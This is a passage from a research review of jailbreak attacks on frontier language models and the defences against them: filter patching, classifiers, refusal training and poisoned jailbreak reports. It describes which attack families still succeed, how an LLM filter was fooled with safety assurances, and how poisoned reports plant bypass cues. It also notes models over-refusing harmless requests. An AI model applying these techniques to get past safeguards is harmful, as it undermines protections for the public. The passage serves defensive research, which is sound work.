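*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) separates these two kinds of attack. Franco, at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, put 7,826 harmful requests to three Anthropic models: Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1. An answer counted as harmful only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, rated it harmful.

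| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six fixed templates | 0.17% | 0.04% | not run |
| Persuasion, one attempt | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Repeated rewriting of one prompt | 7.66% | 4.70% | not run |
| Tree search over many prompts | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |

The fixed templates were Base64, character ciphers, a request split into pieces, a run of example answers, an encyclopedia article and a DAN-style character. Together they produced 80 harmful answers in 46,956 attempts on Opus 4.8 and 17 on Fable 5. Even if a single template, such as Base64 or the DAN-style character, had produced all of them, its success rate would have been only 1.0% on Opus 4.8 and 0.2% on Fable 5. In 2023, Base64 got answers to 38% of Wei and colleagues' requests on Claude v1.3. The two studies used different requests and judges, but that can hardly explain so large a drop.

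Attacks that adapt did far better. In the two lower rows, a second model without safety training plays the adaptive attacker. When these attacks worked, they usually did so after one or two revisions. The attacking model can use any device it likes, including a new character, so these percentages don't belong to any single family. (The figures for repeated rewriting come from only about half of the requests.)

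Fable 5 resisted tree search better than Opus 4.8 mostly because it declined to reply more often. It replied to only 56.1% of the search's prompts, while Opus 4.8 replied to 91.0%. When the models did reply, they were about equally easy to break. The search succeeded on 9.7% of the requests that Fable 5 replied to and 10.1% of those that Opus 4.8 replied to.

Progress against persuasion attacks can reverse. The attack rewrites a request once, using an appeal to authority, a hypothetical case or a role-play, without access to the target's reply. It had almost stopped working on Fable 5, but it succeeded on 7.63% of requests to Fable 5.1, and on 45.6% of those involving psychological manipulation.

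Part of that rise may come from the attacker, because Franco used a newer attacking model for the Fable 5.1 tests and warns that this confounds the comparison. But a better attacker should also have improved the tree search. Among requests that got a reply, the search's success rate rose only from 9.7% to 12.1%, while persuasion's rose from 0.7% to 9.5%. So Fable 5.1 is probably more vulnerable to persuasion, although Franco also changed the model that guided the search, which makes the search results harder to compare.

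### New combinations of known devices

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) tests attacks that combine known jailbreak techniques in fresh wording. The leaderboard, run by the research organisation FAR.AI, covers requests about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, as well as cyberattacks. The researchers collected 67 techniques, mostly from papers, code repositories and online forums, including role-play and other story framings, false claims of authority, encodings, half-finished documents for the model to complete, and follow-up messages. They wrote their own version of each because they expected developers to have patched the widely circulated originals. They didn't compare their versions with the originals, but their expectation fits what happened to GPT-3.5.

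The blocks allow more than 100 million combinations. Timm and colleagues drew 1,000 at random, and an experienced attacker chose another 500 by hand. To pass all three rounds in a subject, a combination had to succeed on at least half of eight requests, then on at least half of 24 others, and finally on at least 75% of all 72. Timm and colleagues call a combination a universal jailbreak if it passes the last round in at least one of the five subjects.

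| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen by an expert | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | none found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | none found |

The previous models from Anthropic and OpenAI, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, had no universal jailbreaks either. On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's combinations were universal, compared with about 6% of the random ones. The expert achieved this mostly by using a few blocks that work well and leaving out those that do nothing or weaken the attack. Both sets of attacks did well on the same models and subjects, so the expert was exploiting known weak points more efficiently and had not found new ones.

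Timm and colleagues also estimated what a careful attacker would pay, using roughly this calculation:

cost ≈ price per attempt × combinations tried before one works × attempts per combination

The attacker in this estimate tests each combination on eight requests and spends about 100 attempts only on those that look promising. For subjects in which the random search had found a universal jailbreak, the estimated cost was $102 to $206 on Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Where the search had found none, the rule of three gave a lower limit of about $14,200. That limit applies to an attacker who works through the same pool of combinations, and someone with a better idea might pay much less.

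Biology was one of the subjects where the random search found no universal jailbreak, even on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. When the expert chose the combinations, Grok 4.3 had ten universal jailbreaks in biology and its successor, Grok 4.5, had none. In the other four subjects, Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3 or more. The changes between the two versions seem to have protected biology but left the attack devices working in the other subjects. A tester who asks only about biology could therefore wrongly conclude that a patch had stopped a family of jailbreaks.

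The zeros for Claude and GPT are good evidence of stronger safeguards, but the 75% threshold is hard to reach partly because the automated judge misses many real jailbreaks. In a check of 600 answers against human labels, it missed 23.6% of real jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the other answers. If those rates held everywhere, the formula from the previous section implies that a jailbreak that truly worked on 80% of requests would score about 62% and fail the test. To score 75%, it would have to work on about 98%. The check found no real jailbreaks in its samples from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, so the judge's miss rate on those developers' models is unknown.

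A model with no known universal jailbreak can still answer some harmful requests. Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak for Opus 4.8, yet Franco's tree search got harmful answers from it on 8.5% of requests. The search could write a new prompt for each request and covered many milder subjects, while Timm and colleagues were looking for one fixed attack that works on most requests about weapons or hacking. They left out attacks that adapt to the target because of the expense. They also point out that the best safeguards came from more than a year's work on layered defences, so the results may owe as much to filters as to the models' own refusals.

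### How long an expert needs

The UK government's AISI has timed human experts, who adapt their attacks as they go. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, compares two models released six months apart. For some categories of malicious request, the later model took 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak. Davies gives times of ten minutes and seven hours, a ratio of 42, presumably for the same two models.

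AISI had still found a way past the safeguards of every system it had tested. As on the leaderboard, protection was strongest for biology. Davies reports that breaking the safeguards took five hours for biological misuse but ten minutes for other harmful content. Davies also says open-weight models were 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

These times predate the models Franco and Timm tested, and they aren't broken down by jailbreak family. They also measure only the first success, which the expert can then share.

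### Personas on models from 2023 to 2025

The fixed DAN template is close to useless on recent Anthropic models, but role-play jailbreaks as a family have lasted longer. *Dr. Jekyll and Mr. Hyde* (Collu, Janssen-Groesbeek and colleagues, 2023), which now includes models from as late as 2025, uses characters with long biographies, including careers and personal flaws that would make them willing to help. Unlike the DAN template, whose character announces that it has no restrictions, these prompts never tell the model to ignore its rules. The target model usually writes the biography itself, so the wording is new each time.

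They tested four such characters (a mercenary, a hacker, a propagandist and a scammer) on 40 questions from Shen and colleagues' collection. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 38 and Gemini 1.5 Flash answered all 40. In an automated version with up to 20 conversations per question, GPT-4o-mini answered 39 and GPT-4.1-mini answered all 40.

Their controls suggest that much of the jailbreak's effect comes from the character. Without any persona, GPT-3.5 Turbo answered one of the 40 questions and Gemini 1.5 Flash none. When given a persona with an ordinary name and no biography, they answered 5 and 14. With villain names that a model had invented, again without a biography, they answered as many as 27 and 31. Personas based on notorious real people did not work, because the models detected the intent. A patch that blocks famous villains would therefore miss an invented one with a sinister-sounding name.

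Collu and colleagues define success generously. They count answers that include an ethical warning, and also answers that only begin to comply, reasoning that the models nearly always gave more detail when asked. In the automated tests, they counted a question as answered if one of 20 conversations succeeded. Success rates would probably be lower under JailMeter's rule. Collu and colleagues also excluded 113 of the 800 conversations with GPT-4o-mini because the model assigned to write the attack refused.

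The evidence is much thinner for the two latest models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3. Collu and colleagues tried only two questions on each, with 20 conversations per question, and both models answered both questions. Gemini refused in three of its 40 conversations. DeepSeek refused in five, each time displaying the harmful answer before replacing it with a refusal. The success rates are high for these two questions, but two successes out of two are compatible with a true rate as low as 22% across all harmful questions, at the 95% confidence level.

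In the same study, Collu and colleagues also tried to reproduce an earlier persona attack, in which a second model writes a short character description for the system prompt and the attacker then makes the harmful request openly. The target model consistently flagged these prompts as violations of its usage policy. They give no numbers, and the open request may have been the problem, since their own characters also tended to break down when the request was too explicit. Still, one persona attack had stopped working while another succeeded on models of the same period, so a single failed prompt is weak evidence about whether the family still works.

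### Lasting prompts and lasting families

A jailbreak prompt can keep working because developers haven't noticed it or haven't acted on it. Shen and colleagues found five prompts that succeeded more than 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest had been online for over 240 days. Three of their 129 rarer prompts still succeeded more than 80% of the time on the patched GPT-3.5, and two of those three came from Discord. Members of one Discord group had asked each other not to post their prompts publicly, to avoid detection, and the prompts took 142 days to reach Reddit. Once a developer has such a prompt, a narrow patch may be enough to stop it.

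A jailbreak family lasts because attackers can replace the variants that stop working. Role-play is the clearest example, as a later section explains, and ciphers may be another. Standard encodings have nearly stopped working on Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, yet most of the jailbreaks that Zhu and colleagues assembled used ciphers. Perhaps developers have defended against the common encodings and experts have moved on to unusual ones.

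Nobody appears to have tested several families of jailbreak on a deployed model just before and just after the same patch. Shen and colleagues come closest, but nearly all of their large groups rely on role-play, instruction override or both, so their results can't show whether the November patch affected cipher attacks. Franco compared successive models on several attacks, but changed the attacker for the last one. Timm and colleagues compared two versions of Grok without knowing what its developer had changed.

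Comparing published averages doesn't fill the gap either. In the MLCommons benchmark, attacks raised the rate of unsafe answers by 19.8 percentage points in an earlier edition and 7.57 in the latest. Maple and colleagues warn against reading the smaller increase as progress, because the models, requests, attacks and judges had all changed. Three models, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, did better under attack than without it, which also lowers the latest average.

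Most rows of the following table therefore compare different models and can't isolate the effect of a patch.

| Family | What happened on patched or newer models | Strength of the evidence | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play and personas | Well-known prompts such as DAN mostly stopped working. Newly written characters continued to work. | Strong for well-known prompts. Moderate for new characters, and weak on the latest two models. | Well-known prompts: GPT-3.5, Opus 4.8, Fable 5. New characters: six GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek models. |
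| Instruction override | It mostly stopped working in well-known prompts that also used a character. | Weak. Shen and colleagues did not test it apart from role-play. | GPT-3.5 |
| Persuasion | Success fell from 3.00% to 0.42%, then rose to 7.63%. | Moderate. The samples are large, but Franco changed the attacker before the rise. | Opus 4.8, Fable 5, Fable 5.1 |
| Encoding and translation | Standard encodings nearly stopped working. Experienced testers still use ciphers. | Strong for standard encodings, weak for unusual ones. There is no comparable test of translation. | Opus 4.8, Fable 5 |
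| Rewording | Verse got past the controls of 31 systems. Newer models resisted better in a mixed set of attacks that included the past tense. | Weak. Neither result isolates a patch. | 31 systems for verse; 12 Llama and GPT models for the mixed set |
| Machine-optimised text | Automated search for readable prompts still succeeded on 5% to 9% of requests. | Strong for readable prompts. Franco did not test gibberish strings. | Opus 4.8, Fable 5, Fable 5.1 |
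| Many-turn conversations | Newer models resisted better in a mixed set of attacks. | Weak. Huang and colleagues prepared the attacks on older models. | 12 Llama and GPT models |
| Combinations | New combinations were often universal on two developers' models and never on two others'. | Strong for fixed attacks in five dangerous subjects, but with no test before and after a known patch. | Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol |

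## Blocking a reported jailbreak with a filter

Changing a filter is usually the quickest way to stop a jailbreak that is already circulating. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) says the company can often adjust its classifiers within one to ten days. Attacks that expose a deeper weakness may need a new kind of defence, which takes weeks to months.

### From one example to a trained filter

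The usual procedure comes from Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*. They assume that some jailbreaks will get through and that the developer can find them afterwards by reviewing the model's answers. The developer then makes the patch in four steps:

1. Collect one or a few prompts in which the new attack worked.
2. Have a language model write many similar prompts, each using the same device for a different harmful request.
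3. Train or prompt a filter on these, along with a set of harmless prompts.
4. Test the filter on fresh attacks of the same kind, on less similar variants and on harmless prompts.

For the second step, Peng and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct an example and told it to summarise the strategy before writing a new prompt. They made 1,000 attempts for each type of attack. Without any generated prompts, attacks succeeded against their best filter 12% of the time, compared with about 1.3% with the full set. The choice of generating model mattered less. Replacing the weakest model with the strongest cut the attack success rate by about 40%, though some of the intermediate steps to a stronger model raised it.

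The generated prompts aren't always faithful to the example. One was meant to ask for a bomb but asked for a household device that could warn the neighbours of an emergency. If prompts like this stay in the training set labelled as attacks, the filter may learn to block prompts for the attack's wording, whatever they request.

### Why a 240-fold fall became a 15-fold one

Peng and colleagues tested the procedure on six types of attack against GPT-4o and two small open models, with the classifier Llama Guard 2 as the starting filter. They used two versions of each attack, one similar to the examples the filter had learned from and one less similar.

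| Attack | Version like the examples | Less similar version |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt refined by an attacking model | Ordinary wording | Adds translated words, misspellings and stray characters |
| Request hidden inside a task | Completing a table or a program | Completing a paragraph |
| Instruction to add a warning and not refuse | That instruction alone | Also dictates the opening words |
| Prompt padded with harmful answers | Fewer sample answers | More sample answers |
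| Gradual escalation over several turns | Plain text | Encoded text |
| Cipher | Caesar cipher or character codes | Morse code |

They compared five ways of using the generated prompts:

- **Fine-tuning.** Train the input classifier further on the attacks and on harmless prompts.
- **Text patterns.** Have a model write search patterns, and block any prompt that matches one.
- **Embeddings.** Convert each prompt into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, then train a simple statistical classifier on the numbers.
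- **Examples on demand.** Show the input classifier the five most similar known attacks each time it judges a prompt.
- **Added reminder.** Attach a short text to the user's prompt that reminds the chat model of its principles.

Fine-tuning the filter worked best. After it had learned from one example of each attack, the attack success rate fell by a factor of more than 240 on familiar versions of the attacks and more than 15 on less similar ones.

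The generated prompts probably explain much of this difference. They use the same technique as the example, so the filter is built from hundreds of prompts in the Caesar cipher and none in Morse code. With one example per attack, text patterns cut the ASR more than 15-fold on familiar versions of the attacks, but on unfamiliar versions they lost much more of their effect than the fine-tuned classifier did.

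Peng and colleagues gave the filter an example of each of the six attacks, so even the less similar versions belong to families it had an example of. The 15-fold figure therefore doesn't measure how well the patch would work against an entirely new family. The attacks were also fixed and did not adapt to the filter.

Fine-tuning the filter caused few additional false alarms, meaning harmless prompts that the filter blocks. Peng and colleagues set the fine-tuned classifier's threshold so that it refused no more of the training prompts than before. Refusals rose only slightly on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. This result slightly overstates how well the method works, because the harmless training prompts also came from WildChat, which the original classifier had probably never seen. Ordinary conversations also contain few harmless requests worded like a jailbreak,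 which a filter trained this way seems most likely to block by mistake.

A filter that is itself a language model can also be manipulated through the prompt. Llama Guard 2 initially blocked every prompt padded with harmful answers, but Peng and colleagues got the attack working again by adding assurances that the prompt was safe.

### Classifier safeguards in production

Anthropic adopted the procedure when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) sets a target of days to weeks, depending on severity, for reinforcing the classifiers against a new jailbreak. The company looks for jailbreaks by monitoring past conversations, hiring firms to watch public forums and black markets, and paying outsiders up to $26,000 for a universal jailbreak.

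Anthropic trains these filters, including Fable 5's biology filter, on examples generated from written rules rather than starting from reported jailbreaks. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that an early version raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 conversations from Claude.ai. It also required about 23% more compute, which made it hard to deploy.

Breaking these systems takes skill and time. In Anthropic's public challenge, 339 people got past the classifiers on the first of eight questions about chemical weapons, but only four did so on all eight. Those four spent an average of about 50 hours each. The answers they got were usually less detailed than those from a model without safeguards, though this may be partly because they moved on as soon as an answer passed.

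Further testing exposed a weakness in checking the prompt and the answer separately. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes attackers who split a request into innocent-looking pieces or had the model answer in coded language. A classifier that read the whole exchange could catch more of these attacks, but it cost 50% more to run. The researchers then reduced the cost with two-stage designs like the one described in the first section.

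The table compares four versions. A jailbreak counts as serious if it got the model to answer more than five of eight test questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| Filter system | Computing cost (first system = 100) | Serious jailbreaks found | Attempts | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
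| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe of internal activity, then a classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The last system clearly costs less to run, but we can be less sure that it is more secure. It had the lowest rate of serious jailbreaks, about 0.005 per thousand attempts, but that rate is based on one success. At the 95% confidence level, the true rate could be as high as 0.028, which is above the first system's 0.019. The test questions and payments also changed between systems, which makes the rates harder to compare. Nobody in the paid programme found a jailbreak that got the third system to answer all eight questions in detail, but experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks using automated tools and a lot of effort.

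The 0.050% comes from a month-long trial in which the filter ran on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. That is one exchange in 2,000, and some of those exchanges may have been real attacks. An average over all traffic can still hide a high rate for one group of users, as biologists found with Claude Fable 5.

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a filter that blocked almost all biology queries, because it preferred false alarms to a delayed release. When the filter triggers, a less capable model answers instead, so a false alarm gives the user a weaker answer rather than none. In August 2026, a retrained classifier reduced these switches by about 85% for biology. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, which left Fable 5 unsuitable for professional biology research.

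### Jailbreak reports that mislead the filter

Attackers can influence what a filter learns when it is trained on their prompts. *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) showed that an attacker could submit working jailbreaks designed to corrupt the training data generated from them. Eighteen such submissions corrupted up to 1% of a 6,000-prompt training set.

An attacker can make the filter block harmless prompts or pass harmful ones. In one set of experiments, the filter began blocking harmless prompts of a kind the attacker had chosen, including 98% of questions about professional law and every multiple-choice question. It blocked an average of only 4.7% on subjects the attacker hadn't chosen, so a developer who checked only the overall false alarm rate could miss the problem. In other experiments, the filter passed up to 96% of harmful requests when they contained an innocent-looking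 cue. The cue also helped jailbreaks get past the filter when they came from families it had just learned to block.

In one of two remedies they tried, Huang, Chang and colleagues had another model inspect each reported jailbreak before it was used. The inspecting model missed 10.3% of the corrupted reports and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the clean ones. Removing the corrupted part of a report often failed too, leaving either an empty prompt or traces of the attack.

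The other remedy was to generate the training prompts with MetaSecAlign, which is built to resist prompt injection. False alarms on professional law fell from 98% to zero. But the researchers tested this remedy only against fixed attacks that cause false alarms, and Nasr and colleagues had already broken MetaSecAlign with adaptive attacks.

The experiments used Llama Guard 4 as the filter and Google's Gemini models to generate prompts, so they don't show that anyone could corrupt Anthropic's own pipeline. They still give developers a reason to break down false alarms by subject and format before installing a retrained filter. That check could reveal the first kind of damage, but the second kind is harder to find because the tester doesn't know which cue to look for.

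### The dispute over Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. A small group of cybersecurity partners received Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. A person close to the White House told Semafor that Amazon had alerted the government, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*. Amazon didn't confirm this.

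On the afternoon of June 12, Anthropic received the export control order barring foreign nationals from using both models. It shut the models off for everyone because it couldn't check its users' nationality. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), officials had provided only verbal evidence. The company understood the reported jailbreak to consist essentially of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws.

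Sacks instead said that Anthropic had refused to fix the jailbreak before the order, and he denied that the order was related to earlier clashes between the company and the administration. Reason's *The White House vs. Anthropic's New AI Model* (2026) describes those clashes, which included Anthropic's refusal to drop its limits on using Claude for mass surveillance.

The White House then reportedly asked for a fix that would block all jailbreaks. Myle's *The White House Wants Anthropic to Block All Jailbreaks* reports that security experts called this impossible and warned that such a standard would halt the release of all frontier models. Testing also couldn't show that a developer had met the standard, because an attack that failed in every test might still succeed occasionally, and an attack that nobody has tried might work.

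People also disagreed about whether the technique was a jailbreak. Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security, read the report at Anthropic's request. She told The Atlantic, in a passage quoted by Willison (2026), that Fable 5 had refused to review deliberately insecure code for security problems but had agreed to fix the code, which was the model "working as intended" for defenders.

Anthropic later found that weaker models, including Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the same demonstration of an exploit. This is good evidence that the reported results gave attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere. It doesn't show whether the same approach would have worked on flaws that only Fable 5 could find.

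Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier against the technique. The classifier blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases and sent the blocked requests to Opus 4.8, but it also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* that access began returning on July 1.

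The 99% figure applies to the specific technique in Amazon's report. Anthropic's announcement gives no rate for variants and no figure for the extra false alarms. Some false alarms were probably unavoidable, because programmers often ask models to fix code and an attacker's request may look the same.

Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to new models and prompt notice of significant jailbreaks. It began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale for judging how serious a jailbreak is. The draft has four criteria: how much more the jailbreak lets an attacker do than existing tools allow, how many tasks it works on, how much effort an attack still requires, and how easily others could find the technique. A jailbreak that only reproduces what weaker models already do would score low on the first.

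### When to filter and when to retrain

A filter is the better first response when a jailbreak is spreading and the developer controls every route to the model. It can also block a subject such as bioweapons without changing how the chat model handles other subjects. Peng and colleagues think that patching jailbreaks after they appear works best when each failure does little harm or when an attacker needs many exchanges. For weapons, Anthropic similarly assumes that an amateur would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. If a single answer could do serious damage, a patch made after the first success comes too late, so the developer needs strong protection before release.

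Retraining makes more sense than a filter when the blocked wording has many innocent uses. An input classifier has to pass or block the whole of a prompt about playing a smuggler, whereas a retrained chat model could play the smuggler and still decline to explain how to make a weapon. A classifier that also reads the answer can make some of the same distinctions, but it takes more compute.

Retraining is also the main option for a model whose weights are public, since anyone who downloads it can run it without the developer's filter. For a hosted model, the developer can install a filter within days and use the same generated prompts to retrain the next version.

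## Retraining the model to refuse, and how far the refusals carry

What a chat model learns from retraining depends on the answers the developer pairs with harmful requests. The least demanding methods train the model only to give a short refusal. More demanding methods train it to work out why a request is harmful, to handle several attack techniques at once, or to ignore whatever a jailbreak adds to a request. Most of these methods lower the attack success rate (ASR) on prompts like the training examples, but lowering it on jailbreak families left out of training is harder.

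### Plain refusal examples

In a 2024 paper, Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested whether refusal training generalises to the past tense. Their attack rewords a request for instructions as a question about how people did it in the past. The attack needs no character, cipher or special software, so a model that refuses the original request but answers the reworded one has learned to refuse more narrowly than its developer intended.

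Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Reasoning with Guidelines to Elicit and Utilize Knowledge*, tested the past-tense attack and three others on models whose refusal training they controlled. They took the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 that had only learned to predict text, and trained each to imitate answers written by GPT-4o. They used two training sets. The small one had 800 harmful requests with refusals and 2,500 harmless requests with helpful answers, and the large one had 5,000 harmful and 30,000 harmless requests. The harmful requests were all worded plainly, so every attack in the test was new to the models.

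| Attack | 8B, 800 refusals | 8B, 5,000 refusals | 70B, 800 refusals | 70B, 5,000 refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (asked plainly) | 7.5% | 3.5% | 11.0% | 1.5% |
| Shared jailbreak prompts, such as DAN variants | 31.5% | 45.5% | 55.0% | 70.0% |
| Telling the model that it is talking in code | 50.0% | 58.0% | 96.5% | 94.5% |
| Past tense | 66.0% | 50.0% | 69.0% | 40.0% |
| Persuasion | 84.0% | 92.0% | 86.0% | 72.0% |

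Training on just 800 refusals blocked about nine in ten plain requests, but each of the four attacks still succeeded at least 30% of the time on both models. Adding data made the past-tense attack less successful and the shared jailbreak prompts more successful. The shared prompts may have worked better because the larger dataset also contained 27,500 more helpful answers, which could have made the models better at following a jailbreak's instructions.

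Wang and colleagues argue that the models had learned enough to refuse these attacks but did not do so reliably. They sampled many answers to each prompt and counted the attack as a failure if any of them was safe. With 64 answers per prompt from the 8B model trained on the large set, the ASR fell from 45.5% to 5% for the shared jailbreak prompts and from 50% to 20% for the past tense. This shows that the model can give a safe answer to most of these prompts, but that does little to reassure a developer, because an attacker can use any unsafe answer it gives.

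In the models' internal activity, plain harmful requests formed a group well apart from harmless ones, but the four attacks overlapped with the harmless requests, which may explain why the refusals didn't carry over. Wang and colleagues conclude that a short, uniform refusal is so easy to learn that the model can rely on superficial cues in the training prompts. The same kind of shortcut would explain why a few typos got past OpenAI's November 2023 patch to GPT-3.5. If all the attacks in a training set share certain phrases, a model or an input classifier can fit the examples by detecting those phrases, and the training doesn't reward it for recognising the role-play behind them.

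Training a model to give plain refusals can fail even against close variants of the attack used in training. Kim, Park and Choi (2026), in *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models*, studied prompts that phrase a harmful request as an unfinished sentence, ending in a few words that invite the model to continue. Models tended to finish the sentence before refusing, and so produced harmful text. Kim and colleagues sorted the closing words into nine categories, such as those that introduce a method, a numbered step or an example. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to break off and refuse on three of the categories.

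Of the three categories, only words that introduce a method became clearly less effective. Of the six categories left out, words that introduce a numbered step also lost some of their effect, but most of the others worked slightly better, and the model wrote more harmful text before refusing. The changes were mostly small, so the safest conclusion is that the protection didn't spread, though there are some signs that the training did harm. The same training backfired more clearly on Qwen3-4B, where refusals came sooner but the ASR rose. Kim and colleagues suggest that Qwen normally interprets such prompts safely, and that teaching it to give abrupt refusals disrupted this.

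Kumarage, Mehrabi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safety Reasoning in LLMs*, saw similar damage in another Qwen model when, as a baseline, they trained it on ordinary safe answers from an existing dataset. Qwen2.5-7B already had safety training, and the extra examples raised the success rate of 12 known jailbreak templates from 27% to 41%. On Mistral-7B, which had no safety training, the same examples lowered it from 49% to 33%. They also made Mistral over-refuse, reducing the share of harmless XSTest questions it answered from 98.8% to 87.6%. A developer who patches a deployed model faces the same risk as in the Qwen experiment, because the model already has refusals that new examples can overwrite.

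### Training on reasons

If a model can learn to give short refusals without understanding the request, a developer can train it on answers that are harder to produce without that understanding. Wang and colleagues gave GPT-4o each harmful request with guidelines for reasoning about it. The guidelines told GPT-4o to work in steps, reflect on its progress and score the safety of its reasoning from 0 to 1. It then had to write a final answer that took the score into account. Wang and colleagues used one model to check that the reasoning followed the guidelines and another to check that the answer was a refusal, and they discarded examples that failed either check.

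They then removed the guidelines from the prompts and trained the Llama models on what remained. For a request x, reasoning T and refusal y, the training raises

p(T, y | x)

which is the probability that the model writes both the reasoning and the refusal when it sees only the request. Users see the final answer but not the reasoning. The harmful requests and the two data sizes were the same as for plain refusals, so this table can be compared directly with the previous one.

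| Attack | 8B, 800 examples | 8B, 5,000 examples | 70B, 800 examples | 70B, 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (asked plainly) | 0.5% | 0.0% | 4.0% | 0.0% |
| Shared jailbreak prompts | 4.5% | 4.0% | 11.0% | 4.0% |
| Telling the model that it is talking in code | 0.5% | 0.0% | 18.5% | 0.0% |
| Past tense | 19.0% | 17.0% | 37.0% | 19.0% |
| Persuasion | 72.0% | 44.0% | 64.0% | 38.0% |

Every figure is lower than the matching figure for plain refusals, and this time adding data never made an attack more successful. Persuasive prompts still worked on more than a third of requests, perhaps because they contain reasons of their own.

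The final step of the reasoning was essential against role-play. The shared jailbreak prompts succeeded 30% of the time against a version trained to reason without reflecting or scoring, hardly better than the 31.5% for plain refusals. Reflection and scoring brought this down to 11%. In one of the remaining failures, the model gave a draft the lowest possible safety score, then stayed in character and answered anyway. Requiring the answer to follow from the score cut the rate to 4.5%. A developer who trains a model on reasons should therefore check its answers too, because sound reasoning can precede a harmful answer.

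Training on reasons also let Wang and colleagues add a rule later without retraining. They tested the models against PAIR, an attack in which a second model keeps revising the prompt, and it succeeded on 68% of requests to the 8B model and 58% to the 70B model. Most of the successful prompts used invented roles or scenarios, so they placed a guideline about roles before each request, and the rates fell to 14% and 4%. For the models trained on plain refusals, the same guideline left the 8B model's rate at 96% and lowered the 70B model's only from 94% to 84%. Because they wrote the guideline after studying the successful attacks, these results test a patch on a known weakness and provide little evidence about unfamiliar ones.

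Methods that train a model's internal activity did better against persuasion, the hardest of these fixed attacks. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, persuasion succeeded 26% of the time after training on reasons, 4% with Circuit Breakers and 2% with latent adversarial training, which disturbs the model's internal activity during training. But Nasr and colleagues broke Circuit Breakers with an adaptive attack, so its low score here may not last once attackers adapt to it.

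Kumarage and colleagues, mostly at Amazon, used several copies of one model to write the reasons. Their method, AIDSAFE, gives the copies five safety policies and a user's request. One copy identifies what the user might want, and another drafts some reasoning and an answer. Two then take turns correcting the draft until they agree or run out of rounds, and a last copy removes repetitive or misleading steps. The researchers trained Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B on 9,000 examples. About half were harmful requests and half were general ones, and none were jailbreaks.

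After this training, the 12 jailbreak templates succeeded 6% of the time on Mistral and 5% on Qwen, far less often than after training on plain safe answers. The templates all came from a public collection, so the result shows that training on reasons also works against well-known prompts it left out, but not how well it would work against new ones. Mistral answered 91.8% of the harmless XSTest questions, more than after training on plain safe answers but fewer than before any extra training. Qwen's rate fell from 99.2% to 93.6%, a larger drop than plain safe answers had caused, and its score on a general knowledge test fell from 75.8% to 60.5%. Reasons written by a single model made the models about as safe as the discussion did but caused more over-refusal.

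Wang and colleagues' models did slightly better on average in tests of coding, mathematics and tool use than models trained on plain refusals. These tests don't measure over-refusal, and a model that reasons about the safety of every request has more chances to reach an unnecessary refusal.

### Training on combinations of known attack skills

Reasons help a model judge the request. Another approach is to prepare it for the ways attackers disguise requests, on the assumption that new disguises mostly reuse old parts. *Adversarial Déjà Vu* (Dabas, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption on attacks from 32 papers published over two years. The researchers used language models to extract the techniques, which they call skills, from each attack. For example, two attacks with different names both pass a harmful request off as academic work.

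According to the project page for *Adversarial Déjà Vu*, the researchers extracted 16,901 skills from the papers and condensed them into a dictionary of about 397. To see whether old skills could account for new attacks, they built a dictionary from attacks published before 15 August 2024 and used it to describe skills from attacks published later. Five to seven entries were usually enough to describe a new skill well. The descriptions improved as the researchers added more attacks to the dictionary, but the improvement levelled off, which suggests that later papers added few new ideas.

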